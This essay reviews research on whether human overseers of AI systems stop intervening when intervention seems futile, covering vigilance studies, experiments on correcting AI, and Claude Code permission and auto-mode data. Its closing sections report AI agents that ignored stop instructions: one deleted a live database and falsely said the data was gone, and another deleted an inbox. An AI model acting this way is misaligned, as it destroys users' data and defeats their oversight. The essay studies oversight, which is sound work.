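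The effect is stubborn. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback. This improved detection of rare targets afterwards, but it also produced more false alarms. (Planting known faults in an overseer's work applies a similar idea.)

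An overseer of a reliable AI system could therefore miss almost a third of its faults even if she fully believes that her interventions work. To test whether a sense of futility causes missed faults, researchers have to compare overseers who face the same error rate, because a group that sees fewer faults will probably miss a larger share of them whether or not its members feel that intervening is futile.

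### Exhaustion, boredom or a poor use of time

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Grier et al. (2003) make this case in *Vigilance is effortful not mindless*. People who monitor report high workloads, and their stress hormones rise, even though the job looks easy. The National Academies Press chapter cites an experiment in which self-reported fatigue increased by 120% during a 40-minute watch. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the theory concerns particular resources that control attention, rather than a general supply of willpower.

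Another explanation is that the work is too monotonous to hold people's attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

The third explanation is that staying on task comes to seem less worthwhile. Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers argued in 2013 that people weigh the value of what they are doing against what else they could do with the same attention. On this view, mental effort feels unpleasant because something else looks like a better use of the mind. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a related argument that motivation and effort lead people to adopt a stricter criterion, even when their senses are as sharp as before.

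Futility has a direct role only in this third explanation. If reporting a signal changes nothing, watching for signals is worth little, and almost any other thought is a better use of attention. Even if every report worked, the observer would still become exhausted and the watch would still be dull, although an observer who thought her reports were useless might let her mind wander sooner.

Mackworth's remedies fit the third explanation fairly well. A telephone call is hardly a rest, and feedback doesn't obviously restore a depleted resource, but either could make the task seem more worthwhile for a while, even though telling people to be attentive doesn't make their attention any more useful. But a call could just as easily help by interrupting a daydream or waking someone up. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in different proportions in different settings, and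 these experiments don't rule that out.

A more basic obstacle to drawing conclusions about futility is that, in a typical vigilance experiment, pressing the key to report a signal doesn't affect what happens next. *The role of choice in vigilance performance* (Dember, Galinsky and Warm, 1992) lists this lack of control among the features that make such tasks stressful. But since it is the same for everyone, comparing the groups can't show how much it contributes to the decline in performance. A better experiment would give two groups identical displays and error rates, but let one group's reports stop a simulated loss. If that group's hit rate stayed high for longer, futility would be part of the explanation.

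### Feedback and choice

The closest experiments change what observers know about their performance or give them some choice in the task. Dember and colleagues cite two studies in which even false feedback helped people monitor better. This suggests that believing someone is evaluating the work can matter as much as learning from mistakes.

Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to search for rare cancers in 500 mammograms each, 20 of which had images of tumours added. After each block of trials, the researchers gave one group false feedback, saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that this group was missing about 40%. The group then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Its members had become more willing to report a cancer, but no better at distinguishing scans with cancer from those without. Telling another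 group that they were doing slightly better than average had no measurable effect.

Telling these participants that they were missing cancers made them report more, because it gave them a reason to. This need not contradict the research on helplessness, because they would have had a reason to stop if they had been told that nobody followed up their reports.

In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues emphasised the medical importance of the search, and participants missed fewer cancers. In the overseer's model, this corresponds to increasing B, the harm that a successful intervention averts. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters on a screen but not for cancers, perhaps because looking for cancer was already motivating.

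Accurate feedback after every trial can make monitoring worse. Caruso and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people searching for road hazards or immature blood cells became overcautious about rare targets only when they received such feedback. Each confirmation that an image had contained no target also reminded them how rare targets were. Mackworth's remedy could therefore backfire for an overseer who learns that 49 of her last 50 decisions were correct approvals. Hearing what happened after she rejected the other one might help her more, because it would give her some evidence of whether intervening works, which feedback on accuracy does not.

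Dember and colleagues tested the effect of choice on 80 students, who watched a bar of light flash every 1.5 seconds and pressed a key when a flash was shorter than usual, which 2.5% were. Half the students first chose between an easy and a difficult version. The choice was an illusion, because the experimenters had assigned the versions at random. Of the 40 students who chose, 28 asked for the easy version and only 20 got it, so at least eight did a harder task than they had requested.

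Detection declined in both groups over five ten-minute periods, but significantly less among students who thought they had chosen. Averaged over the whole watch, the difference between the groups was not significant. Dember and colleagues argued that choice had kept the students perceptive, since it affected their hits but not their false alarms. Their argument is open to an objection that Thomson and colleagues later raised, because false alarms had fallen to about 1.7% by the second period and 1.5% by the third, leaving little room for a difference in caution to appear.

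The experiment suggests that people can sustain their monitoring better if they feel they have a say, even when they have none. It is weaker evidence about futility, because the students chose what to watch for but had no influence over what their reports would achieve. An overseer who picks her own cases may stay alert for longer but still find that nobody acts on her rejections.

### How automation changes the feeling of control

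The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own action caused an event. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate how much control they felt. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

A less direct method relies on time perception. People usually judge the same interval between a movement and its effect to be shorter when the movement is voluntary, so researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. These estimates are harder to bias than ratings, but they vary a lot from trial to trial and do not always match what people report feeling.

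Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people who had no particular expertise in flying. In a flight simulator, avoiding another aircraft in their path required choosing a new heading, setting it on the controls and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, participants did all three. At successively higher levels, the computer chose the heading, then also set it, and finally carried out the whole manoeuvre.

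After each trial, participants estimated the time between engaging the command and seeing whether it had worked. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With every step up in automation, their estimates got longer and their ratings fell. The two measures were closely correlated within each person (−0.84 on average), although each correlation was based on only four levels of automation.

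These participants were right to feel that they were doing less when the computer chose and set the heading. The aircraft still did not turn until they pressed the button, so pressing it made as much difference as when they had worked out the heading themselves. Yet they felt less responsible for the result. A clerk who approves an AI system's decisions may likewise feel like a bystander, even if no decision takes effect without her. She could have this weak sense of agency and still believe that a rejection would work.

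People can also feel more in control when they have less control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had participants follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected some of their error. Moderate help raised their ratings of control, which began to decline only when the computer was correcting more than 90% of the error. Participants seem to have taken credit for a good result that was mostly the computer's work.

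A response to a person's action can increase their sense of control even when it is irrelevant to the task. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, after telling them that the computer would often stop it regardless. On trials where the computer was in control, participants rated their sense of agency an average of 6.08 out of 10 if the circle flashed when they pressed the key, compared with 5.82 if it did not. The difference is small, but it suggests that a review screen could mislead overseers into feeling more effective just by flashing "correction received", even if the system discards every correction.

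Researchers have rarely tested whether a weaker sense of agency leads people to intervene less. Berberian and colleagues left the link with performance to future work. Ueda and colleagues made the cursor disappear if participants stopped moving it for more than a second. *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2020), an earlier experiment with the moving circle, required a key press on every trial and displayed a warning if participants did not respond. These rules make sense for studying how an action feels, but they prevent participants from giving up.

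The existing evidence is mostly indirect. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research in which people paid more attention to events they controlled, and in which brain responses to the consequences of actions were weaker when the sense of agency was reduced. They also cite a study in which drivers braked later in an emergency if they had been using cruise control. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but the drivers still failed to prevent a crash. Wen and colleagues suggest that the drivers were not mentally engaged. The drivers may also have trusted the car to stop by itself.

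Feeling less control need not lead to less action in any case, as some participants in Hew and Bramley's slider game showed.

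## Experiments in which people correct or override an AI

A direct test of futility would give people an AI system to correct, apply the corrections from half the participants, discard the rest, and count how many corrections each group goes on to make. Participants would have to be free to stop, and both groups would have to keep seeing errors at the same rate. This is hard to arrange because a system that learns from corrections leaves people with less to correct. Researchers could solve this by letting corrected errors stay corrected while new ones appear equally often in both groups.

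Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people stop correcting an AI when their corrections have no effect, although the prediction is familiar. Victor Yocco, who studies how people use business software, writes in UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026) that once a system has repeated a recommendation three or four times after the user corrected it, the user concludes that it does not learn and stops correcting it. He bases this on his own interviews and gives no counts, so "three or four" is an impression.

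*Say it or AI it* (2025) reports an experiment on correcting text in virtual reality, in which people could switch between a voice method and an AI method. They switched from voice to AI after an average of 2.11 failures, and from AI to voice after 2.03. The researchers observed these failures rather than causing them. Still, people seem to give up on a correction method quickly and try another if they have one. An overseer with only a "reject" button has no other method to try.

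### Correcting a face detector

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment that came close to varying whether corrections appeared to work. The researchers asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, on which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. About half the workers corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each image as right or wrong. The researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some workers, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

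Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it did not. But people who corrected the boxes trusted it less than those who only marked the images, regardless of how its accuracy changed. They also thought it was less accurate. The researchers attribute this to errors being easier to remember, because fixing one takes longer than confirming a correct answer.

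However, the falling accuracy may not have made corrections look useless. Workers who saw the system improve agreed more strongly that it used their input correctly than workers who saw no change, but those who saw it get worse did not differ significantly from either group. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that these workers gave more feedback in the last round than in either earlier one, so their feedback may have been fresh in their minds when they answered.

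In a later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, the same researchers (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied the belief directly. The experiment involved 107 people and the same kind of photographs, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked the images. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would update itself between rounds, and the others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. A 45-second pause between rounds made the updates more believable.

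Believing that the system was updating had no significant effect on trust, on estimates of its accuracy, or on how much people thought it had changed. Correcting the boxes made people think the system had changed for the worse. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their summary that correcting also lowered trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment, and the evidence for lower trust comes from 2020.

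In these results, the work of correcting the system affected people's opinion of it, whether or not they thought it was learning from them. This counts against a simple futility account, in which people turn against a system because their corrections have no effect. If that were the whole explanation, people who thought the system was learning from them should have had a higher opinion of it than people who knew it was not.

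There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. People in the updating groups only weakly believed that the system used their feedback correctly. Their average rating was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, with enough spread that many must have been neutral or disagreed. They had also just watched a system that was supposedly learning make as many errors as before, so no group saw its corrections work. Two of the four groups were carried over from the 2020 experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people among all four. An experiment of this size could also easily miss differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

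The bigger problem is that trust is the wrong outcome. Everyone had to give feedback on every image, so nobody could show that they had given up, and someone who trusts a system less has more reason to check it. In the earlier model of an overseer deciding whether to inspect, 2% of outputs were faulty and inspecting stopped being worthwhile once efficacy fell below 0.415. If correcting errors led her to believe that 3% were faulty, she would go on inspecting until efficacy fell below

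(3 / (0.03 × 0.8) + 20) / 500 = 0.29

She could distrust the system, believe that most of her corrections failed, and still keep checking.

### Correcting a text classifier

In the 2026 paper's other two experiments, participants reviewed 45 textbook passages that a program had classified as history or computer science. They also saw the five words that had counted most towards each decision. The first experiment used 144 online workers and the second used 94 computer science students. One group gave the program no feedback, another corrected its classifications and rated the five words, and a third also picked better words. The researchers told both feedback groups that the program would learn from them, but its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

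Giving feedback did not significantly change trust or estimates of accuracy in either experiment. But people in every group came to think the program was getting more accurate, including those who had no reason to think it was learning. With the photographs, people had thought accuracy was falling when it was constant.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because one task is more subjective than the other. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so they think correcting the detector feels like fixing its mistakes. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so giving feedback on those choices feels more like influencing how the system works. However, they did not vary subjectivity on its own, and the two systems also differed in that only the text program explained its decisions.

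Whatever the cause, people misjudged the trend in both directions. An overseer who corrects obvious errors might conclude that her corrections are failing when the system's performance hasn't changed. One with a more subjective task might believe that her corrections improved the system when it did not improve. Whether correcting an AI feels futile could depend on the type of task as well as on what happens to the corrections.

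### Edits that a model follows or ignores

Older research on topic models measured how closely a system follows its users' instructions. A topic model finds groups of words that often occur together in a collection of documents, and some versions let people edit the groups. In *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?*, Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2019) gave these edits a control score. For a single word, the score is the change in the word's rank divided by the change the user wanted. A score of 1 means the model did exactly what the user asked, and a negative score means it did the opposite.

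In one example, a user wants to add "injustice", which ranks 1,035th, to a topic about law. One method moved it to the top and another only to 631st. If the user wanted it at the top, the second method's score is

(1,035 − 631) / (1,035 − 1) = 0.39

The word moved more than 400 places, but a user who sees only the top ten words would think that nothing had happened.

The model did not move the word further because it was too rare in the documents. In general, the methods that followed edits more closely produced less coherent topics. So a system may be right to resist a correction, but an overseer who cannot see why will struggle to tell this from being ignored. Kumar and colleagues ask how a model should signal that a user's wishes don't fit the data.

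They used simulated users, who could not become discouraged. Smith-Renner and colleagues turned to how people perceive these models in *Digging into user control* (2020), which covers both failures to follow edits and unexpected changes elsewhere in the model. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues studied how quickly a recommendation system responds to feedback in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*. Even a slow system still responds, so speed affects how easily people can see their influence rather than whether they have any.

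Honeycutt and colleagues also review earlier work in which people felt ignored. Team members trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader asked for it and then disregarded it. Users of intelligent systems who felt their feedback changed nothing became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. This is a reason to avoid feedback buttons that have no effect, but frustrated people may complain more before they stop giving feedback.

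The best-known finding in this area is that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would still improve their results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly.

The participants were deciding whether to use the algorithm, and a little influence over it seems to have affected that decision a lot. An overseer has to decide whether to keep correcting the algorithm, so the result may not be good news for oversight. A control that achieves very little could make her comfortable with a system she would otherwise have objected to, without leading her to intervene more often.

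### Feedback to a Tetris player

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) recruited volunteers online to train a Tetris program, and analysed the 51 who completed the set-up correctly. The volunteers had seven days and could stop whenever they liked. They watched the program place pieces and pressed one key to reward a move and another to penalise it. The program learned to predict these responses and chose the moves it predicted would be rewarded most.

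Some volunteers saw only the game. Others also saw a graph of either how many lines the program had cleared in each game so far or how uncertain it was about each move. The uncertainty measure was high when the position was unlike those in which the trainer had already given feedback. The table gives averages, with feedback and pieces shown relative to the group that saw only the game.

| What trainers saw | Feedback given | Pieces placed during training | Feedback per piece | Lines cleared per game afterwards |
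|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 926.5 |
| Performance graph | 2.65 | 6.65 | 0.40 | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty graph | 4.90 | 3.74 | 1.31 | 645.1 |

All the programs learned in the same way, so feedback was equally effective in every group, and the graphs changed only what trainers could see of the results. This is probably the best evidence that visible effects keep people giving feedback when they are free to stop, although a graph also makes a game more interesting and gives trainers something to beat.

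Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, perhaps because their feedback changed the bar immediately. The programs they trained played worst, though the differences in play were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that these trainers were trying to shrink the bars rather than improve the play. An organisation that shows overseers a running total of "corrections accepted" could similarly get more corrections without getting better ones.

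Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that people who train such programs usually give a lot of feedback early on and very little later. The decline could come from discouragement, or from the program learning to play well and needing less correcting. Trainers in the performance group kept going for much longer than those in the game-only group but gave less than half as much feedback per piece.

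In an earlier experiment, Knox and colleagues programmed an agent to choose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse, and trainers responded by giving feedback more often. Those trainers could see what happened when they did nothing, unlike an overseer who always intervenes. But the agents performed worse overall, so this method would be a poor way to run a real system.

### Physicians and a failing AI

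Overseers can also fail when nothing suggests that they find intervening futile. In a randomised trial (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

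The physicians got 81% right in the first block and 58% in the last. Only six mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

The physicians still overrode the AI, though. Each question had only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override. The physicians answered correctly 58% of the time. In the first block, they overrode the AI at most 29% of the time, even if none of their own errors (19% of answers) coincided with any of the AI's (10%). Their override rate therefore at least doubled, but they still gave the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time in the last block.

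Trust and self-doubt explain these results more naturally than futility does, because the physician's answer was final and overriding the AI always worked. However, the trial did not report a measure of perceived futility, and no real patient depended on the answers.

Half the physicians had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help people resist bad advice. Overall it made no difference, but in the last block these physicians got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's.

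This procedure resembles the earlier idea of recording an overseer's judgement separately from her action, but it records her judgement only before she sees the AI's answer. A physician who then switches to that answer may sincerely have changed her mind. To find out whether she let through an answer she still thought was wrong, researchers would have to ask for her private judgement again after she had seen it.

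### Programmers who kept checking

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows more precisely where active overseers go wrong. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They reviewed the code after it was finished, and could run it, edit it or question the agent about it. They did not answer the approval prompts that many coding agents show as they work.

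Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than run the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks.

Much of that activity could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants tested for a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects by other routes.)

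In at most four of the 43 failures, the participant recognised a fault and let it through anyway, a pattern that suggests futility or fear. Those participants may instead have been unable to fix the code.

The reason people checked so superficially in the other tasks is less clear. In 23 of them, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its work. They may not have known what else to test, since beginners caught only 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers caught 57%. Some may also have decided a closer look was not worth the time. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. In the model, low stakes correspond to a low B, the harm an intervention averts, rather than a low e. Participants could change the code themselves and run it again, so they had little reason to doubt that a correction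 would work.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They checked no more often than in the first round, but were better at recognising a defect when their checks exposed one. Practice could account for some of this improvement. Seeing the results did not make their confidence more accurate.

A visible failure may also have made participants more attentive for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, so the difference may not replicate. If it does, a single task with correct code is enough to make people less careful, even though none of their interventions has failed. An experiment on futility would then need to match its groups on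 both the number of errors they see and the order in which they see them.

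## How people supervise AI coding agents

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment reviewed code after the agent had finished writing it. In everyday use, a coding agent also runs commands on its user's computer, and it often has to ask permission first. Someone who works with one all day may answer hundreds of these requests. The companies that make the agents keep records of the answers. These records cover far more people than the experiments did, and most of those people are doing work they care about. However, the records don't show what people believed when they clicked.

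### How an agent asks permission

In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Before running a project's tests, for example, it displays the command with a short description and waits for the user's answer. Anthropic's documentation shows four possible answers: approve this command, approve it and all similar ones in future, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

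In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, takes the user's place in reviewing the agent's actions. Another mode bypasses nearly all checks. The user can also ask for a plan before the agent changes any code. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for changes. The user can also interrupt the agent while it is working.

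When an agent prompts the user for approval, it waits for an answer, so even a user who has stopped paying attention will keep clicking. Users have to interrupt without being prompted, which requires them to be watching, notice a problem and think it worth stepping in. Someone who had given up on influencing the agent might therefore keep approving prompts but would have little reason to interrupt.

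### Why users approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that a classifier would take over most of these decisions. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after being asked many times to approve a system's actions.

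The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of commands should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, but an inattentive user who refuses a few at random might have the same approval rate.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This makes the 97% harder to interpret. The people most inclined to approve everything now see few prompts, so the people who still see many should be more careful than average. But broad rules also let through commands that users perhaps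 should have refused.

Futility is an unlikely reason for turning off the approval prompts. A user who thought the agent would ignore a refusal would want to give it less access to their computer. Users more likely turn the prompts off because they trust the agent or are irritated at having to stop work to click "yes".

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. If they felt generally unable to influence the agent, they should approve plans just as readily as prompts. They could still feel that refusing prompts is futile, because the agent may just try another way of doing the same thing, whereas rejecting a plan produces a new plan. In Abramson and colleagues' terms, such users would have a specific explanation for failure rather than a global one, so they would give up on prompts but not on plans.

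There are simpler explanations, though. Rejecting a plan is also how users ask for changes to it, so many rejections may be an ordinary part of drafting. Plans come up less often than commands, and a bad plan can waste more work. Users may also be better able to judge plans than commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who leaves the choice of commands to the agent may not know enough to object to one.

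### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with such a command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

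The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it let through. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline seen in vigilance experiments, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it did not, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

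Futility is a poor explanation for the decline, because nothing in the study was designed to make refusals fail. What testers did learn from a long run of harmless prompts was that dangerous commands were rare. In the earlier model of an overseer deciding whether to inspect, suppose that she starts a session as though she had already seen one dangerous command in 50. After 50 safe prompts, her estimate falls to 1 in 100, and after 100 safe prompts to 1 in 150. If every refusal works, an inspection is then worth

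0.02 × 0.8 × 480 = 7.68 minutes at the start

0.01 × 0.8 × 480 = 3.84 minutes after 50 prompts

0.0067 × 0.8 × 480 = 2.56 minutes after 100 prompts

Each inspection takes 3 minutes, so the overseer stops inspecting somewhere between 50 and 100 prompts, even though she never doubts that pressing "no" would block the action. A permission prompt takes only seconds to read, but the same argument applies with smaller numbers. Tiredness or a habit of pressing "yes" would produce the same decline in inspections.

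None of these explains why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired or learn that danger was rare. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, and some may not have recognised the danger. They also had little reason to look closely, since the code wasn't theirs and they would lose nothing if a file was deleted. People protecting their own projects may well do better than 13.6%, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

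Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result. It published the comparison in a post that announced auto mode would become the default and promoted it as a way to leave newer models working unattended for hours. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work, where people did have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manually approved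 sessions will include more work in which a mistake does serious damage.

### Experienced users interrupt more

If supervising a coding agent taught people that intervening was futile, they should intervene less as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that they approve less by hand but interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

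In Anthropic's interpretation, people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions does not look like helplessness, since users don't have to interrupt. Most interruptions were probably not outbursts of frustration either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which they presumably expected the agent to use. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

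Losing some control can make people try harder before they give up, as several of the studies reviewed by Abramson and colleagues found, so a rise in intervention need not mean that intervening works. That phase would have to last a long time to explain a higher rate among people with hundreds of sessions behind them. There are more serious reasons for caution:

- People who decided that correcting the agent was pointless may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The experienced group contains only those who stayed.
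- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic mentions this possibility itself.
- The two trends may come from different people. Some users might approve everything and look away, while others approve by hand and interrupt constantly. To show that people who stop approving actions continue to watch, Anthropic would need to report how often they interrupt in the sessions that run on automatic approval.

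The rise in automatic approval could also have several causes. Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. But Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. A sense of futility could contribute if users had found that refusing individual actions achieved little, but they would also have to believe that interrupting the agent achieved more.

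Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they probably had less to correct, and the drop need not mean they were giving up.

The clearest sign of people giving up is among beginners. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions, including some that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Users whom a model rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the work, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

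Novices may have given up because they did not know how to steer the agent, which is Anthropic's explanation. That would be personal helplessness in Abramson and colleagues' sense, since a more skilled user could have succeeded. But the expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An expert who had stopped correcting the agent out of discouragement could therefore be rated lower, and her abandoned session would then be counted as a novice's.

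Nobody asked the users in these studies whether they thought their refusals or interruptions made a difference. The companies could learn something about this from their existing logs. Sometimes a user refuses a command and the agent then achieves the same result with a different one. If users refuse less often after this happens than after a refusal that prevents the result, perceived futility is a likely reason, particularly if both groups previously refused at the same rate.

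### Agents that carried on after a stop instruction

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a database of business contacts with Replit, an AI coding service. He had imposed a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives. By his count, Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters not to do this. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it.

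He resumed work the next day. On July 20 he tried and failed to impose another freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he wrote there is "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

The user is describing perceived futility, and he seems to have been right. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. SaaStr, the company Lemkin founded, later wrote that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible. It also doubted that a planning-only mode, one of the fixes Replit promised, would fully solve the problem.

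Even so, Lemkin did not become passive. Within days Replit announced it would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one could not damage the other. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin praised the "mega improvements" and kept using the service, partly because he already knew how it worked. He told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent's claim that data was gone.

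His later account, SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, describes how he changed his method. He kept the company's main website and content where the agent could not reach them. For a tool that estimates what start-ups are worth, he did the calculations elsewhere and gave the agent only the finished tables, so it had less to alter. He also read the critical parts of the code himself and tested them with real data. SaaStr has since reported building more than 12 apps this way.

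So Lemkin gave up on telling the agent to stop and put more effort into other kinds of intervention. The people correcting text in virtual reality similarly switched methods after about two failures. Lemkin had alternatives that an overseer with only a "reject" button would not have. He owned the project, could decide what the agent had access to, and had a large enough following to get a public reply from Replit's chief executive.

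Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, also found another way to intervene. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent rather than a coding agent, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) adds that the agent had ignored repeated commands to stop. It had lost the instruction to ask for approval when it condensed a long conversation to fit within its limited memory, a process called compaction.

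Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" because she had tested the agent only on a small inbox before giving it the full one. In Abramson and colleagues' terms, this explanation is unstable because she can avoid the mistake next time. It gives her little reason to expect that stopping an agent will always fail.

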